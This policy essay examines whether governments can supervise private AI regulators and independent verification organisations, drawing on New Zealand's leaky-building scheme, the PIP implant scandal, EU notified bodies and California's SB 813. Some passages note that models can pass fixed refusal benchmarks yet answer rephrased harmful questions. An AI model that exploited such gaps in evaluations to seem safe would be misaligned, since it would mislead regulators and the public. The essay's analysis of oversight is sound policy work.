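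The two limits work better together than either would alone. A developer can't pass with a model that refuses everything, because it would meet the first limit but fail the second. An official with no knowledge of machine learning could check the totals.

Interpreting the totals is much harder. On a bank of 500 forbidden questions, a model may answer 25 and still pass, and the percentage is the same whether those answers are mildly offensive jokes or working instructions for making a poison. The percentage also covers only the questions in the bank. A developer that assembles its own bank has a motive to choose questions its model handles well, and a model trained on similar questions may refuse them all but answer a user who rephrases one. Hadfield and Clark write that the effect of the thresholds on the quality and cost of AI systems remains unknown. Their effect on safety is at least as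 uncertain, because harm depends on what people get from a model and do with it, which a refusal rate does not measure.

### Vague and precise targets

A government that writes a vague target leaves the technical judgement to whoever interprets the target, who may be a public expert group, a private regulator or eventually a court. If the private regulator interprets the target, the supervising agency can't call the regulator lax without offering a better interpretation.

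A precise target makes enforcement easier, but setting one is difficult. The government must know which measure tracks the harm and whether it will still do so once developers are trying to score well on it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. China's standard suggests that a state can produce precise numbers quickly if it has a technical body to write them, but judging whether they are the right numbers takes people who understand how models fail.

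The claim that setting goals requires no engineering expertise holds best where the government can count the harm directly. For frontier models, the political goal may be easy to state, but turning it into a target that a supervising agency can enforce is largely technical work.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand ran a scheme with many of the same parts from 1993, which became one of the best-known failures of outcome-based regulation. The political scientist Peter May wrote about it in a 2003 article subtitled *The Saga of Leaky Buildings*. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites May among many authors who asked which oversight failure allowed the damage.

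The Building Act 1991 replaced prescriptive building standards with a national code that described the required results. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the government wanted more innovation and efficiency in construction. It also wanted better inspection, so it let private certifiers compete with local councils, which had held a monopoly. A builder could follow an "acceptable solution", a design that officials had approved in advance, or propose an "alternative solution" and show by tests, comparison or expert advice that it would meet the code.

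Clause E2, on moisture, required "adequate resistance to penetration by, and the accumulation of, moisture from the outside", as recorded in the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *North Shore City Council v The Attorney-General* (2012). Further clauses required roofs to shed water, and walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Under the code, whoever approved a building had to decide whether a particular wall would do so.

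The Building Industry Authority, a public body, supervised the system. It reviewed the work of private certifiers and councils, accredited products and ruled on disputes. The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *McNamara and Ors v Auckland City Council* (2012) describes how a developer could choose a private certifier instead of the council, which then had to accept the certifier's finding that the building met the code. The Authority approved certifiers for particular clauses of the code, could limit their powers, and kept a public register of the limits.

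This system was narrower than a regulatory market for AI would be, because the certifiers judged builders' methods and did not write their own requirements. But like such a market, it combined outcome targets, competing private certifiers chosen by the companies being regulated, and a public agency that oversaw the certifiers.

A Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand from the mid-1990s. These houses had no eaves, and their smooth cladding was often fixed straight onto the timber frame without a drainage cavity. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its wind drives rain into joints. Water got behind the cladding, could not drain, and rotted the frame. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), which the Authority itself commissioned, describes some frames in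 which substantial parts had rotted within two years of construction.

Hunn and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost of repairs to apartments over the previous decade at NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. By 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that repairing all affected homes would cost NZ$11.3 billion, assuming 42,000 failures, with a possible range of 22,000 to 89,000. The two estimates cover different sets of buildings, but the gap between them still suggests that people knew very little about the scale of the problem when the inquiry began.

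Layton points out that the larger figure is a repair bill, not the net cost of changing the law. Zuccollo and Hensen report that Layton converted it to 1991 prices, discounted it and made other adjustments to reach a net cost of about NZ$1.4 billion. An extra 1.8% a year in building productivity would have offset that. Zuccollo and Hensen judge the evidence of a net loss inconclusive, which is fair, although they don't show that the new code produced such a gain. The losses also fell on particular families, many of whom could sue only the council because the builder or developer had gone out of business.

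Parliament replaced the Act in 2004 and abolished the Authority. Mumford's thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the new regime as still performance-based but more conservative. Under the *Building Act 2004*, private certifiers had until 31 May 2006 to apply for registration as building consent authorities. Anyone doing this work now had to pass an assessment of technical competence, resources and procedures. When Layton wrote, 69 councils had qualified and no private organisation had.

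### How much of the failure came from the target

Hunn and colleagues supply the best evidence against vague targets, because they compare two parts of the same building code. Inspectors and certifiers told them that the clauses on moisture and durability were so vague that people avoided them. The clause on structural strength came with highly prescriptive acceptable solutions and detailed criteria for judging alternatives. The same inspectors, checking the same buildings under the same law, shifted their effort towards this clause, which they knew how to check. Structural strength may also be easier to assess, and engineers had long studied it, so the wording was probably not the only reason for the shift.

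A writer in the trade magazine Building Today disagrees, arguing that no leaky building complied with the code, so the code's statements of performance were not at fault. On this account, the official guidance was deliberately thin. The original acceptable solution for moisture gave only nominal coverage of three types of wall cladding and no effective coverage of windows, because acceptable solutions were meant for simple buildings and architects were supposed to use their own skill for anything more ambitious. The legal point is sound, but it doesn't help a certifier, who has to approve a drawing before a rotten frame can prove that the wall failed to resist water adequately. The certifier needed to know which features of the drawing predicted rot, and neither the target nor the official guidance explained that.

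Hunn and colleagues accept that councils and certifiers could not have had the skills to assess every alternative solution. These inspectors came to depend instead on producers' statements and product appraisals, often without questioning them. According to edited excerpts from the inquiry's final section, which the journalist Andrew Laxon published, the official guidance on moisture and durability lacked any objective or quantitative criteria, and the Authority had too few staff and too little power to fulfil its role.

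The Authority's reviews also failed to find the problem. It judged North Shore City Council's procedures adequate in 1995, and its 2001 review was similar. It strongly criticised the council in 2003, after the leaks had become a public scandal. The council sued over the 1995 review, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case before trial because the Authority owed the council no legal duty of care. As a result, no court decided whether a careful reviewer would have found the fault in 1995.

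Soon afterwards, a well-informed authority could probably have found abroad the knowledge that New Zealand's target lacked. Hunn and colleagues recount that Vancouver's moratorium on most buildings with one such cladding, plaster over insulating foam, took effect in January 1996. That March, North Carolina adopted guidelines that effectively ended the use of versions without drainage. Yet in April 1999 North Shore City Council approved The Grange, an apartment complex with cladding fixed directly to untreated timber. Nobody with the power to tighten the target had acted on the foreign evidence in time. The Authority's chairman later apologised for not telling the responsible minister about the leaks until 30 April 2002, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*.

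The Authority sometimes acted against a private certifier. It restricted one firm, Approved Building Certifiers, to a single acceptable solution for moisture, and Auckland City Council had to take over perhaps several hundred of the firm's jobs. But the firm still issued a final certificate for the house in the *McNamara* case after losing the power to do so, and the council accepted it. The wording of the target played no part in this failure.

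Many other causes had little to do with it either. Hunn and colleagues list declining trade skills, poor coordination between subcontractors, pressure to build cheaply and quickly, and planning rules that encouraged risky shapes. Inspectors said market fees were too low to allow more inspections. Competition may have contributed to this, but the inquiry found little difference in performance between councils and private certifiers, and did not consider either a fundamental cause. Large housing companies that kept to familiar designs generally avoided the leaks. Similar buildings also failed in North America, so New Zealand's law can't be the whole explanation. Good Returns' *Building Act Sound* (2002) reports that the inquiry's final section found the Act fundamentally sound but in need of improvement.

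The vague target was probably necessary for the disaster but not sufficient. Builders could not have introduced so many changes so freely under the old prescriptive standards. But a knowledgeable authority might have required a drainage cavity in 1996, even under an equally open code. The vague wording made the system depend on technical judgement, and the government had not made sure that anyone in the system could supply it.

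### Starting loose and tightening later

Hadfield and Clark would address vagueness by having the expert group make its principle more specific over time. The group would give early guidance to companies that planned to apply, decide the first applications, and then evaluate the licensed companies, perhaps frequently at first. This seems sensible when nobody yet knows the best measure, since a number chosen too early could commit a whole industry to a bad test. Planning to revise targets also at least allows for a recurring pattern that Mumford describes in *Best Practice Regulation* (2011), in which people adopt a regulatory approach with optimism, become disappointed and then put forward a new ideal.

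New Zealand also tightened its rules as evidence arrived, but it took more than a decade, partly because the evidence did not reach anyone who could interpret it. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* cites weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code. Hunn and colleagues found that owners settled many claims out of court under confidentiality agreements, which left no public record to learn from. Zuccollo and Hensen add that a builder would probably have attributed a leak to a faulty part that needed replacing, when the fault lay in how the parts worked together.

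An expert group for biological misuse would face the same obstacles. Red-teaming companies would keep many findings confidential, for good reasons, and a developer that learned of a successful attack might fix only that weakness. The group would need the power to collect reports of failures from every licensed company, and enough skill to recognise when several share a cause.

The group also could not wait for harm to reveal a bad target. New Zealand's officials eventually learned from rotten walls what their building code had missed. With biological weapons, the warning has to come from tests, so the group must judge whether a newly discovered attack invalidates last year's passes. To keep pace with model releases, it must do this within months, while New Zealand's officials had years.

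Zuccollo and Hensen warn that making rules more prescriptive can strand investments that companies made under the old ones and discourage innovation. A new target might rule out a testing method on which a private regulator had spent heavily. If the expert group tightened its requirements after every alarming news report, investors would have less reason to fund the new tools that Hadfield and Clark want the market to produce. Tighter rules also don't guarantee results. *Weathertightness*, from New Zealand's building research organisation BRANZ, cites several studies that still found leaks in houses less than ten years old, despite the changes since the mid-2000s.

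The group's first decisions may be its hardest, because it will have no record of what good red-teaming by licensed companies looks like. Hadfield and Clark expect it to base those decisions on the first applicants' submissions, so the applicants would strongly influence what the group takes "state-of-the-art" to mean. New Zealand's inspectors were in a similar position when manufacturers brought them new claddings, and many simply accepted the appraisals. To do better, the expert group would need members who could attack a model themselves, and it would need them before it granted the first licence.

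## Granting and withdrawing licences

Like the expert group for red-teaming, an agency granting a first licence has no past results to consider, so it must decide from documents, interviews and perhaps some trial work. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires an organization that wants to become an IVO to submit its qualifications, evidence that it meets the state's criteria, and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It must also supply any documents the state needs to verify this information.

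The agency must consider at least four criteria: whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the developers it assesses.

### What an application can show

A lawyer or an accountant can check the last two criteria fairly well from company registers, bank records and contracts. The contracts show whether the applicant's fee depends on the assessment's result, which California forbids. These checks matter because a firm that a developer secretly controls would be useless, however clever its tests were.

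| What the agency examines | What a generalist can establish | What takes a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and funding | Whether a developer owns a share or supplies most of the income | Very little |
| Fees | Whether payment depends on the result | Very little |
| Procedures | Whether rules on conflicts, records and complaints exist, and whether staff follow them | Whether the rules suit the way testers work |
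| Staff | Degrees, past jobs and references | Whether these people can find weaknesses in current models |
| Methods | Whether the plan is complete and consistent | Whether the tests would find a dangerous model |

Staff are harder to judge than ownership. A generalist can confirm that an applicant's chief tester has a doctorate and spent three years at a frontier developer, but not that the tester is good at breaking models. In older professions an agency can rely on another body's examination, for example by requiring a chartered accountant. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued that AI auditing has no equivalent, in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). They called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards for audits and auditors' conduct. They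 had reason to stress the gaps because they opposed the bill, which would register auditors, but the committee's own staff also saw the missing framework as the main obstacle to compulsory audits.

An applicant's methods are the hardest part of its application to judge. Two applicants might both propose to test whether models help people make biological weapons. One would use 500 fixed questions, a pass mark and a procedure that anyone could repeat. The other would give three specialists a week with each model and let them adapt their attacks to its answers. If the 500 questions are already public, developers may have trained their models to refuse them, and the second plan would then be much more likely to find a dangerous model. A reviewer who didn't know this would probably license the first applicant, because its plan looks more rigorous.

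The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications. An applicant need not have a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation from a recognised body or independently validated methods. The association represents companies that IVOs might assess, and it wanted California to rely on international standards instead. But the complaint identifies a real problem, because each missing requirement would have let a generalist agency draw on the judgement of an earlier client, an accreditor or a validator.

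Relying on an accreditation body helps only if that body has the expertise the agency lacks. A body that had never tested a frontier model could confirm that an applicant kept good records and followed its own procedures, but the agency could do that itself. A strict requirement for past experience would favour the few people who have already done such work, mostly for the developers. The association itself warns that licensing too early could entrench particular methods before anyone knows which are best.

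### Taking a licence away

An agency can refuse a licence more easily than it can withdraw one. An applicant has to convince the agency, so the agency can refuse because of its own doubts. To withdraw a licence, the agency usually has to establish that the firm is at fault, while the firm fights to keep its business. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs American federal agencies, an agency must normally give a licensee written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to withdraw the licence. The firm can challenge a withdrawal in court. Judges tend to give agencies some latitude on technical findings, but the agency must still explain its reasoning, and the firm will bring its own experts.

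SB 813 lists six matters the state must consider when deciding whether to suspend or terminate an IVO. An investigator without technical training could prove four of them from documents and computer logs: false statements, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and at least the more obvious lapses in cybersecurity. The other two are failure to follow "appropriate standards" and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. To prove incompetence, the state would need a witness who can explain what a competent IVO would have done.

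An agency with few such witnesses will tend to bring the cases it can win without them. It may punish a capable IVO for careless paperwork while an incapable one with immaculate files keeps its licence. Other IVOs would then have good reason to spend more on records and less on tests.

A fixed term makes withdrawal less important. Under an early version of SB 813, summarised in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), each licence expired after three years and the firm had to apply again. The burden of proof would then have been on the firm, and the agency would not have had to win a case against it. The final law sets no term. Short licences, like frequent changes of target, may discourage investment in new testing tools, but for an agency with modest expertise they are probably still more useful than a strong power of revocation that it can't often use.

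Withdrawing a licence also depends, as Hadfield and Clark recognise, on whether developers can move to another regulator. If five private regulators have equal shares of the market and one loses its licence, each of the others has to take on 25% more work. If there are only two, the other's work doubles. A specialist firm can't double its staff in a few weeks, so developers would have to wait for assessments or the government would have to let them go without.

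A government may hesitate to withdraw a licence when few other firms could do the work. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and then collapsed, to show how much an auditor has to lose. But Andersen's collapse in 2002 also reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the firm's criminal conviction, too late to revive it. The same year, American prosecutors settled with another of the giants, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers attributed this partly to fear of reducing the number to three. The problem can be worse where the law relies on a single private body. The Securities and Exchange Commission may revoke FINRA's registration, but no other body is ready to replace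 it.

### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

The European Union has licensed private examiners of medical devices since the 1990s. Manufacturers generally need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell any but the lowest-risk devices. Notified bodies are organisations, usually private companies, that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which may be in another member state. Notified bodies check devices against rules written by legislators, so they have less freedom than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. Otherwise, the system is one of the closest large-scale precedents for a regulatory market.

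Its worst known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its application. At least 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. After surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures, French health officials inspected the factory in March 2010 and took the implants off the market. A French court later sent the company's founder to prison for fraud.

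PIP's notified body was a German firm, TÜV Rheinland. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the firm visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Elisabeth Schmitt, the German patient who brought the case, argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

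If she was right, TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud without advanced knowledge of silicone. A bookkeeper could have compared the amount of approved gel that PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. The authority supervising TÜV Rheinland could have seen, without any medical training, that the firm always gave notice of its visits. PIP is therefore evidence against the strongest form of Weil's objection, because a suspicious generalist can detect some disastrous failures. The comparison with AI is limited because PIP secretly departed from an acceptable design, whereas with a frontier model everyone may honestly follow an approved plan that is inadequate.

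The aftermath shows how hard it is to prove that a private examiner was at fault. The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, and had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland of negligence in 2015, but another in Paris found it negligent in 2021, eleven years after the scandal broke. TÜV Rheinland meanwhile remained a notified body and gained approval under the EU's new medical device law in 2019.

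After the PIP scandal, the European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years and check that a manufacturer's purchases of crucial materials matched its output. These checks were aimed at the kind of fraud PIP had committed, and generalists could carry them out. The Commission also changed how governments approve notified bodies. National authorities had previously assessed their own applicants, and some were thought to be easier to satisfy than others. This mattered because a certificate from any notified body gave access to the whole European market. From 2013, experts from the Commission and two other member states had to take part in the assessments as a joint team.

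The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 kept these joint assessments. The national authority first reviews the application. Outside experts, normally three, then examine the file, visit the applicant with the authority and report what the applicant must correct. The applicant proposes remedies, and the experts give their opinion on them before the authority decides. This lets a small country draw on specialists it doesn't employ, and means a lenient authority has to defend its view to colleagues from abroad.

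The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 in the years after the scandal, as some gave up the work and others lost or narrowed their approvals. This suggests the new examiners were stricter, though it doesn't prove that the firms that left were the weakest.

Joint assessment was also slow. Notified bodies could apply under the 2017 law from 26 November 2017, and the first was approved in January 2019. Only about 20 had qualified when the law took full effect in May 2021. Manufacturers struggled to find one with free capacity, and in 2023 the EU gave them until 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to replace their old certificates. The pandemic and stricter rules for devices also contributed to the backlog. Supervisors were stretched too, and the Commission lengthened the wait before a notified body's first full reassessment from three years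 to five, partly to free experts for new applications.

Taking fourteen months to approve a testing company is tolerable in an industry whose products stay on sale for a decade. But a frontier AI developer may release several models in that time, so an agency that took as long would be judging methods designed for models that had already been replaced.

### The staffing rule in the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that already need outside certification and some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. They don't certify frontier models, which the Commission's AI Office oversees directly. Article 28 is one of the few legal provisions anywhere that require expertise of the supervisor as well as the private examiner. Each national authority that approves notified bodies must have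 "an adequate number of competent personnel", with the expertise their jobs require in fields such as information technology, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights.

The rule at least makes it unlawful for an authority to lack expertise. But it sets no minimum number of staff, so an authority could argue that one AI specialist among several lawyers is adequate. Article 28 also bars these authorities from selling advice or offering the same services as the bodies they approve. This prevents an authority from competing with its licensees, but makes it harder for its staff to keep up their skills by doing assessments themselves.

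Under the AI Act, one country's authority decides on an application. The Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence. They must find any weakness from the paperwork, because the Act doesn't require the joint assessments, with site visits, that the EU introduced after PIP. The Commission can investigate later if it doubts a body's competence.

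In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that would leave the staffing rule unchanged. An addition to Article 28 would let an organisation that also certifies other products, such as medical devices, apply once and undergo one assessment for both roles. This would save work for applicants and authorities, but the assessors would need to know about AI as well as the product, or the AI part of the assessment could become a formality.

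### California's three versions of SB 813

SB 813 began as a much more ambitious scheme than the one that became law. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, with Fathom as its sponsor. Over the next 18 months, successive versions of the bill named three different supervisors and reduced the legal benefits of certification.

Under the bill's first version, the attorney general would have licensed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", its early name for IVOs. If one of them certified a developer's model, the developer would have been immune from claims for injury or property damage unless its misconduct was intentional. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts, whose report appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), called this "near total immunity". In their example, a company notices serious faults in the certified software of its self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road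 anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer.

The analysts also doubted whether the attorney general could "monitor the monitors" continuously. The attorney general would have had to judge the "viability and rigor" of an applicant's evaluation methods and decide later whether new technology had made them obsolete. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise and that the state should give the job to an office that had it. A coalition of consumer and children's groups pointed out that the bill seemed to require the attorney general to grant at least one licence even if no applicant deserved it. The coalition added that the attorney general could revoke a licence for inaccuracies only if they were "material", and for departures from the plan only if they were systematic.

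The bill's author then agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The attorney general would still have had to accept or reject an applicant's plan without modifying it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations described the cost to the Department of Justice as unknown but potentially significant, and the bill let the attorney general recover reasonable costs through fees.

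By January 2026 the bill had dropped the presumption and replaced the attorney general with a new state AI commission. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a body that would compare testing methods, advise the government, keep a public register and license IVOs. This was closer to the expert supervisor that Hadfield and Clark have in mind. By the summer the plan also called for the commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a stricter one for developers that wanted to show they had done more.

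Two of the proposed commission's seven seats were for companies that develop or use AI, and one was for an academic who studied AI safety. The others were for civil society, workers, the accounting profession and the attorney general. This group was well suited to deciding whose interests the standards should protect, but probably only the academic and perhaps the two business members could have judged a test of a frontier model. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to evaluate methods in medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the point seriously and suggested giving the commission more staff or specialised working groups.

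The Assembly's appropriations analysts, also quoted by CalMatters, expected that kind of expertise to bring ongoing costs that would "likely" total tens of millions of dollars. The commission would have had to hire AI experts on contract to turn the working groups' advice into standards, and employ new staff to manage the contract, run meetings and keep the standards up to date. Its parent agency had existed for about a month when the analysts wrote. The estimate covers standards for all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show what licensing a few IVOs would cost. But it is one of the few official estimates of what a government would pay to supervise this market, and it shows that even the supervisor expected to hire outside technical experts.

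McNerney's amendments of 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the state-written standards, and gave the job of licensing to the Government Operations Agency, a general administrative department that already oversees the state's technology office. Both houses passed this reduced version of SB 813 on 30 August, the Senate by 37 votes to none (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), and the governor signed it ten days later. Weil's essay had described SB 813 in July as a failed bill.

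| Version | Supervisor | What certification brings the developer | Official estimate of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Attorney general | Near-total immunity, soon cut to a presumption of reasonable care | Unknown, potentially significant |
| January to August 2026 | AI commission, with seven members in the later drafts | No presumption; by July, an audit counts as evidence in court | Likely tens of millions of dollars |
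| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as evidence in court | Unknown |

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its application requirements, its criteria and its procedures for suspending licences. The law provides no money for this and, unlike the earlier versions, no power to charge fees. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must consult others as appropriate, possibly including IVOs. This will bring in knowledge that the agency lacks. But the engineers work for potential clients of the IVOs, and an agency without its own specialists will struggle to tell whether the engineers recommend a criterion because it is sound or because their employers can easily meet it.

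The agency will also learn little from the IVOs' reports. Each IVO must send an annual summary of its standards and methods, with any changes to its funding and governance. It may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety if it explains the redaction and keeps the full version for five years. The law doesn't expressly let the agency inspect an IVO's work or repeat one of its tests. The agency might include such checks in its suspension procedures, but it would need people able to carry them out.

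The weak supervision matters less than it would have in 2025, because the licence now has less legal effect. No developer has to hire an IVO, and a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not accept it as proof of reasonable care. A lax IVO can still mislead customers, but it can no longer deprive an injured person of a lawsuit. The Business Software Alliance fears that companies will feel pressure to buy audits anyway, for use in court. If they do, or if the legislature later makes audits compulsory, the licences will become much more important than the agency that grants them was set up to handle.

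Anthropic, which supported the law, argued that IVOs could assess the capabilities of advanced models and their potential to cause catastrophe, whereas ordinary AI audits cover only a company's internal controls. A general administrative department will decide who is fit for this demanding role.

### Connecticut, Congress and the White House

In Connecticut, the Department of Consumer Protection approves the IVOs for the state's pilot. A separate institute, IMRP, must evaluate the programme and make recommendations, according to the state legislature's research office, OLR (2026). The pilot is one section of the Connecticut General Assembly's 153-page *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which also covers baby food, donation bins, e-cigarettes and land surveyors' licence fees. A department with duties like these knows how to examine an applicant's papers and discipline a dishonest trader, but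 it has much less reason to employ anyone who can judge a test of an AI model.

A small pilot is still a reasonable way for such a department to learn. With at most five organisations, officials can get to know each one, and since developers take part voluntarily, closing one IVO would do little harm. A separate body also evaluates the results, so the department won't be the only judge of its own choices. Whether the pilot produces useful evidence depends on who does the evaluation, because evaluators who look only at how many developers took part and how satisfied they were could mistake a lax IVO for a success.

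Virginia is considering who should supervise IVOs before it decides on licences. Its Joint Commission on Technology and Science must study whether an existing agency or a new one should license them, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Illinois is making audits compulsory, and its law requires auditors of frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial accounting, a court can consult a large body of such rules, but few exist for AI so far. It will therefore be hard to show that an AI auditor fell short.

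The federal proposals come closest to giving the work to a technical agency. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would direct a Center for AI Standards and Innovation to license IVOs, set their qualifications and review their audit results. The centre could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence, discipline the IVO in other ways, and refer a developer to the attorney general. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff.

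The centre would also evaluate AI systems itself, so its staff would know from experience what a good test looks like and could testify in court as the expert witnesses that a consumer department lacks. This is a strong design, but it supports step 5 of Weil's argument, because an agency that can test frontier models and examine every IVO's results already has much of the ability needed to oversee five or so developers directly.

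The FRONTIER AI Act (H.R. 9925), which also relies on licensed IVOs, was still a bill in late October 2026, when the Transparency Coalition wrote that federal law on IVOs would come "eventually".

Under a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will have to check. Starting early has practical advantages, but it reverses the order of a regulatory market, in which the target is set first.

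| Scheme | Who supervises the private bodies | Main powers | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Government Operations Agency | License, suspend, terminate | No new money; advice from working groups |
| Connecticut | Department of Consumer Protection | Approve up to five organisations | Consumer officials; a separate institute evaluates |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | License, review audits, suspend, revoke | Technical staff, if Congress funds them |
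| White House accord | Developers choose their own auditors | Voluntary commitments | Depends on each developer |

### Who may hold the secrets

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that private regulators would hold some of the developers' most sensitive secrets, so the government might also have to vet their security. A company that tests a frontier model for biological or cyber risks will learn which attacks get past the model's safeguards. It may also see unreleased models and details of how the developer built them. Foreign spies who can't get into the developer's network might find it easier to get into the network of a testing company with 40 employees, which might hold several developers' secrets.

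California's law requires the state to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an IVO, but it doesn't include security among the minimum criteria for becoming one. The agency could add it, and probably should, because suspending an IVO after a theft doesn't recover the stolen secrets.

National governments already have expertise in security vetting. They have investigated defence contractors' employees for decades, and investigators don't need to understand machine learning to find undisclosed debts or foreign ties. Inspecting a company's computers takes more technical skill, but intelligence and cybersecurity agencies have it. Governments may know more about security than the private regulators do.

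But the vetting would make the other shortages worse. Security clearances can take months, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens who might not qualify for one. Excluding them would shrink the pool from which both private regulators and the supervising agency recruit. Vetting would also make a licence harder to withdraw, because a replacement regulator would need cleared staff before taking over any clients. American states face another obstacle, because only the federal government can grant national security clearances. California could license an IVO by itself, but it would need federal help to find out whether the IVO's staff could be trusted with classified information.

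## Detecting lax regulators from the results of the developers they oversee

A supervising agency may be able to assess a private regulator's competence by how much harm the regulator's clients cause, even if the agency can't tell from the regulator's files whether its staff are competent or understand its methods. If one regulator's clients cause twice as much harm as similar developers under other regulators, the agency has reason to suspect that the regulator is lax. Hadfield and Clark propose this approach for self-driving cars. It is probably the most attractive reply to Weil's objection, because far more people can count crashes than can judge a test of an AI model.

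### When counting harm is enough

An agency can detect a lax regulator from its developers' results only if the harm is frequent, visible, quick to appear and traceable to a developer. If the harm is rare, the agency has too few cases to tell laxity from bad luck. If it is hidden, the laxest regulator may have the fewest recorded harms. If it is slow to appear, a lax regulator can collect fees for years before anyone notices. The agency must trace the harm to a developer and then to the regulator that passed the system. The second step is harder if the developer has since changed regulators or updated its software.

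| Harm | Frequent | Visible | Quick to appear | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Yes | Yes | At once | Yes |
| Bias in hiring software | Yes | Only in records of many applicants | Within months | Usually, unless the employer altered the software |
| Defaults on rated bonds | Mostly in a slump | Yes | Often after years | Yes |
| Help with a biological weapon | No | Perhaps not before an attack | Unknown | With difficulty |

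Hiring software is an intermediate case. A rejected applicant can't see how the software treated everyone else, so the agency would need employers' records on thousands of people. With those records, an ordinary statistician could compare the clients of different regulators, provided the government had already chosen a measure of fairness.

### How long a rare harm takes to reveal anything

The arithmetic for 300 failed attacks on a model also applies to years without a serious incident. Suppose every developer has the same chance of an incident each year, and incidents are independent. After n developer-years (one developer operating for one year) without an incident, the agency can be 95% confident only that the annual rate is below roughly 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05.

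If five frontier developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe, the agency would have 50 developer-years of data, which would put an upper limit of about 6% on each developer's annual chance of causing one. At that limit, the chance that at least one of the five causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 27%, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that anyone's oversight works.

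Telling a lax regulator from a strict one takes much longer. Suppose each of a strict regulator's clients has a 1% chance of an incident each year, and each of a lax regulator's clients has a 2% chance. To have at most a 5% risk of condemning the strict regulator and about an 80% chance of catching the lax one, the agency needs about 900 developer-years of data. In that much data, the strict regulator's clients would cause nine incidents on average and the lax regulator's 18, and the agency would condemn any regulator whose clients had caused 15 or more. A regulator with five clients would take 180 years to supply the data.

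The agency could detect an extremely lax regulator sooner. If each of the regulator's clients had a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, 30 developer-years of results would be enough, which would take six years for a regulator with five clients. But the agency would expect three serious incidents in that time. That may be acceptable if the incidents cause minor financial losses, but not if each one kills thousands of people.

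### The evidence from self-driving cars

Self-driving cars produce far more data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or three instead of about 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

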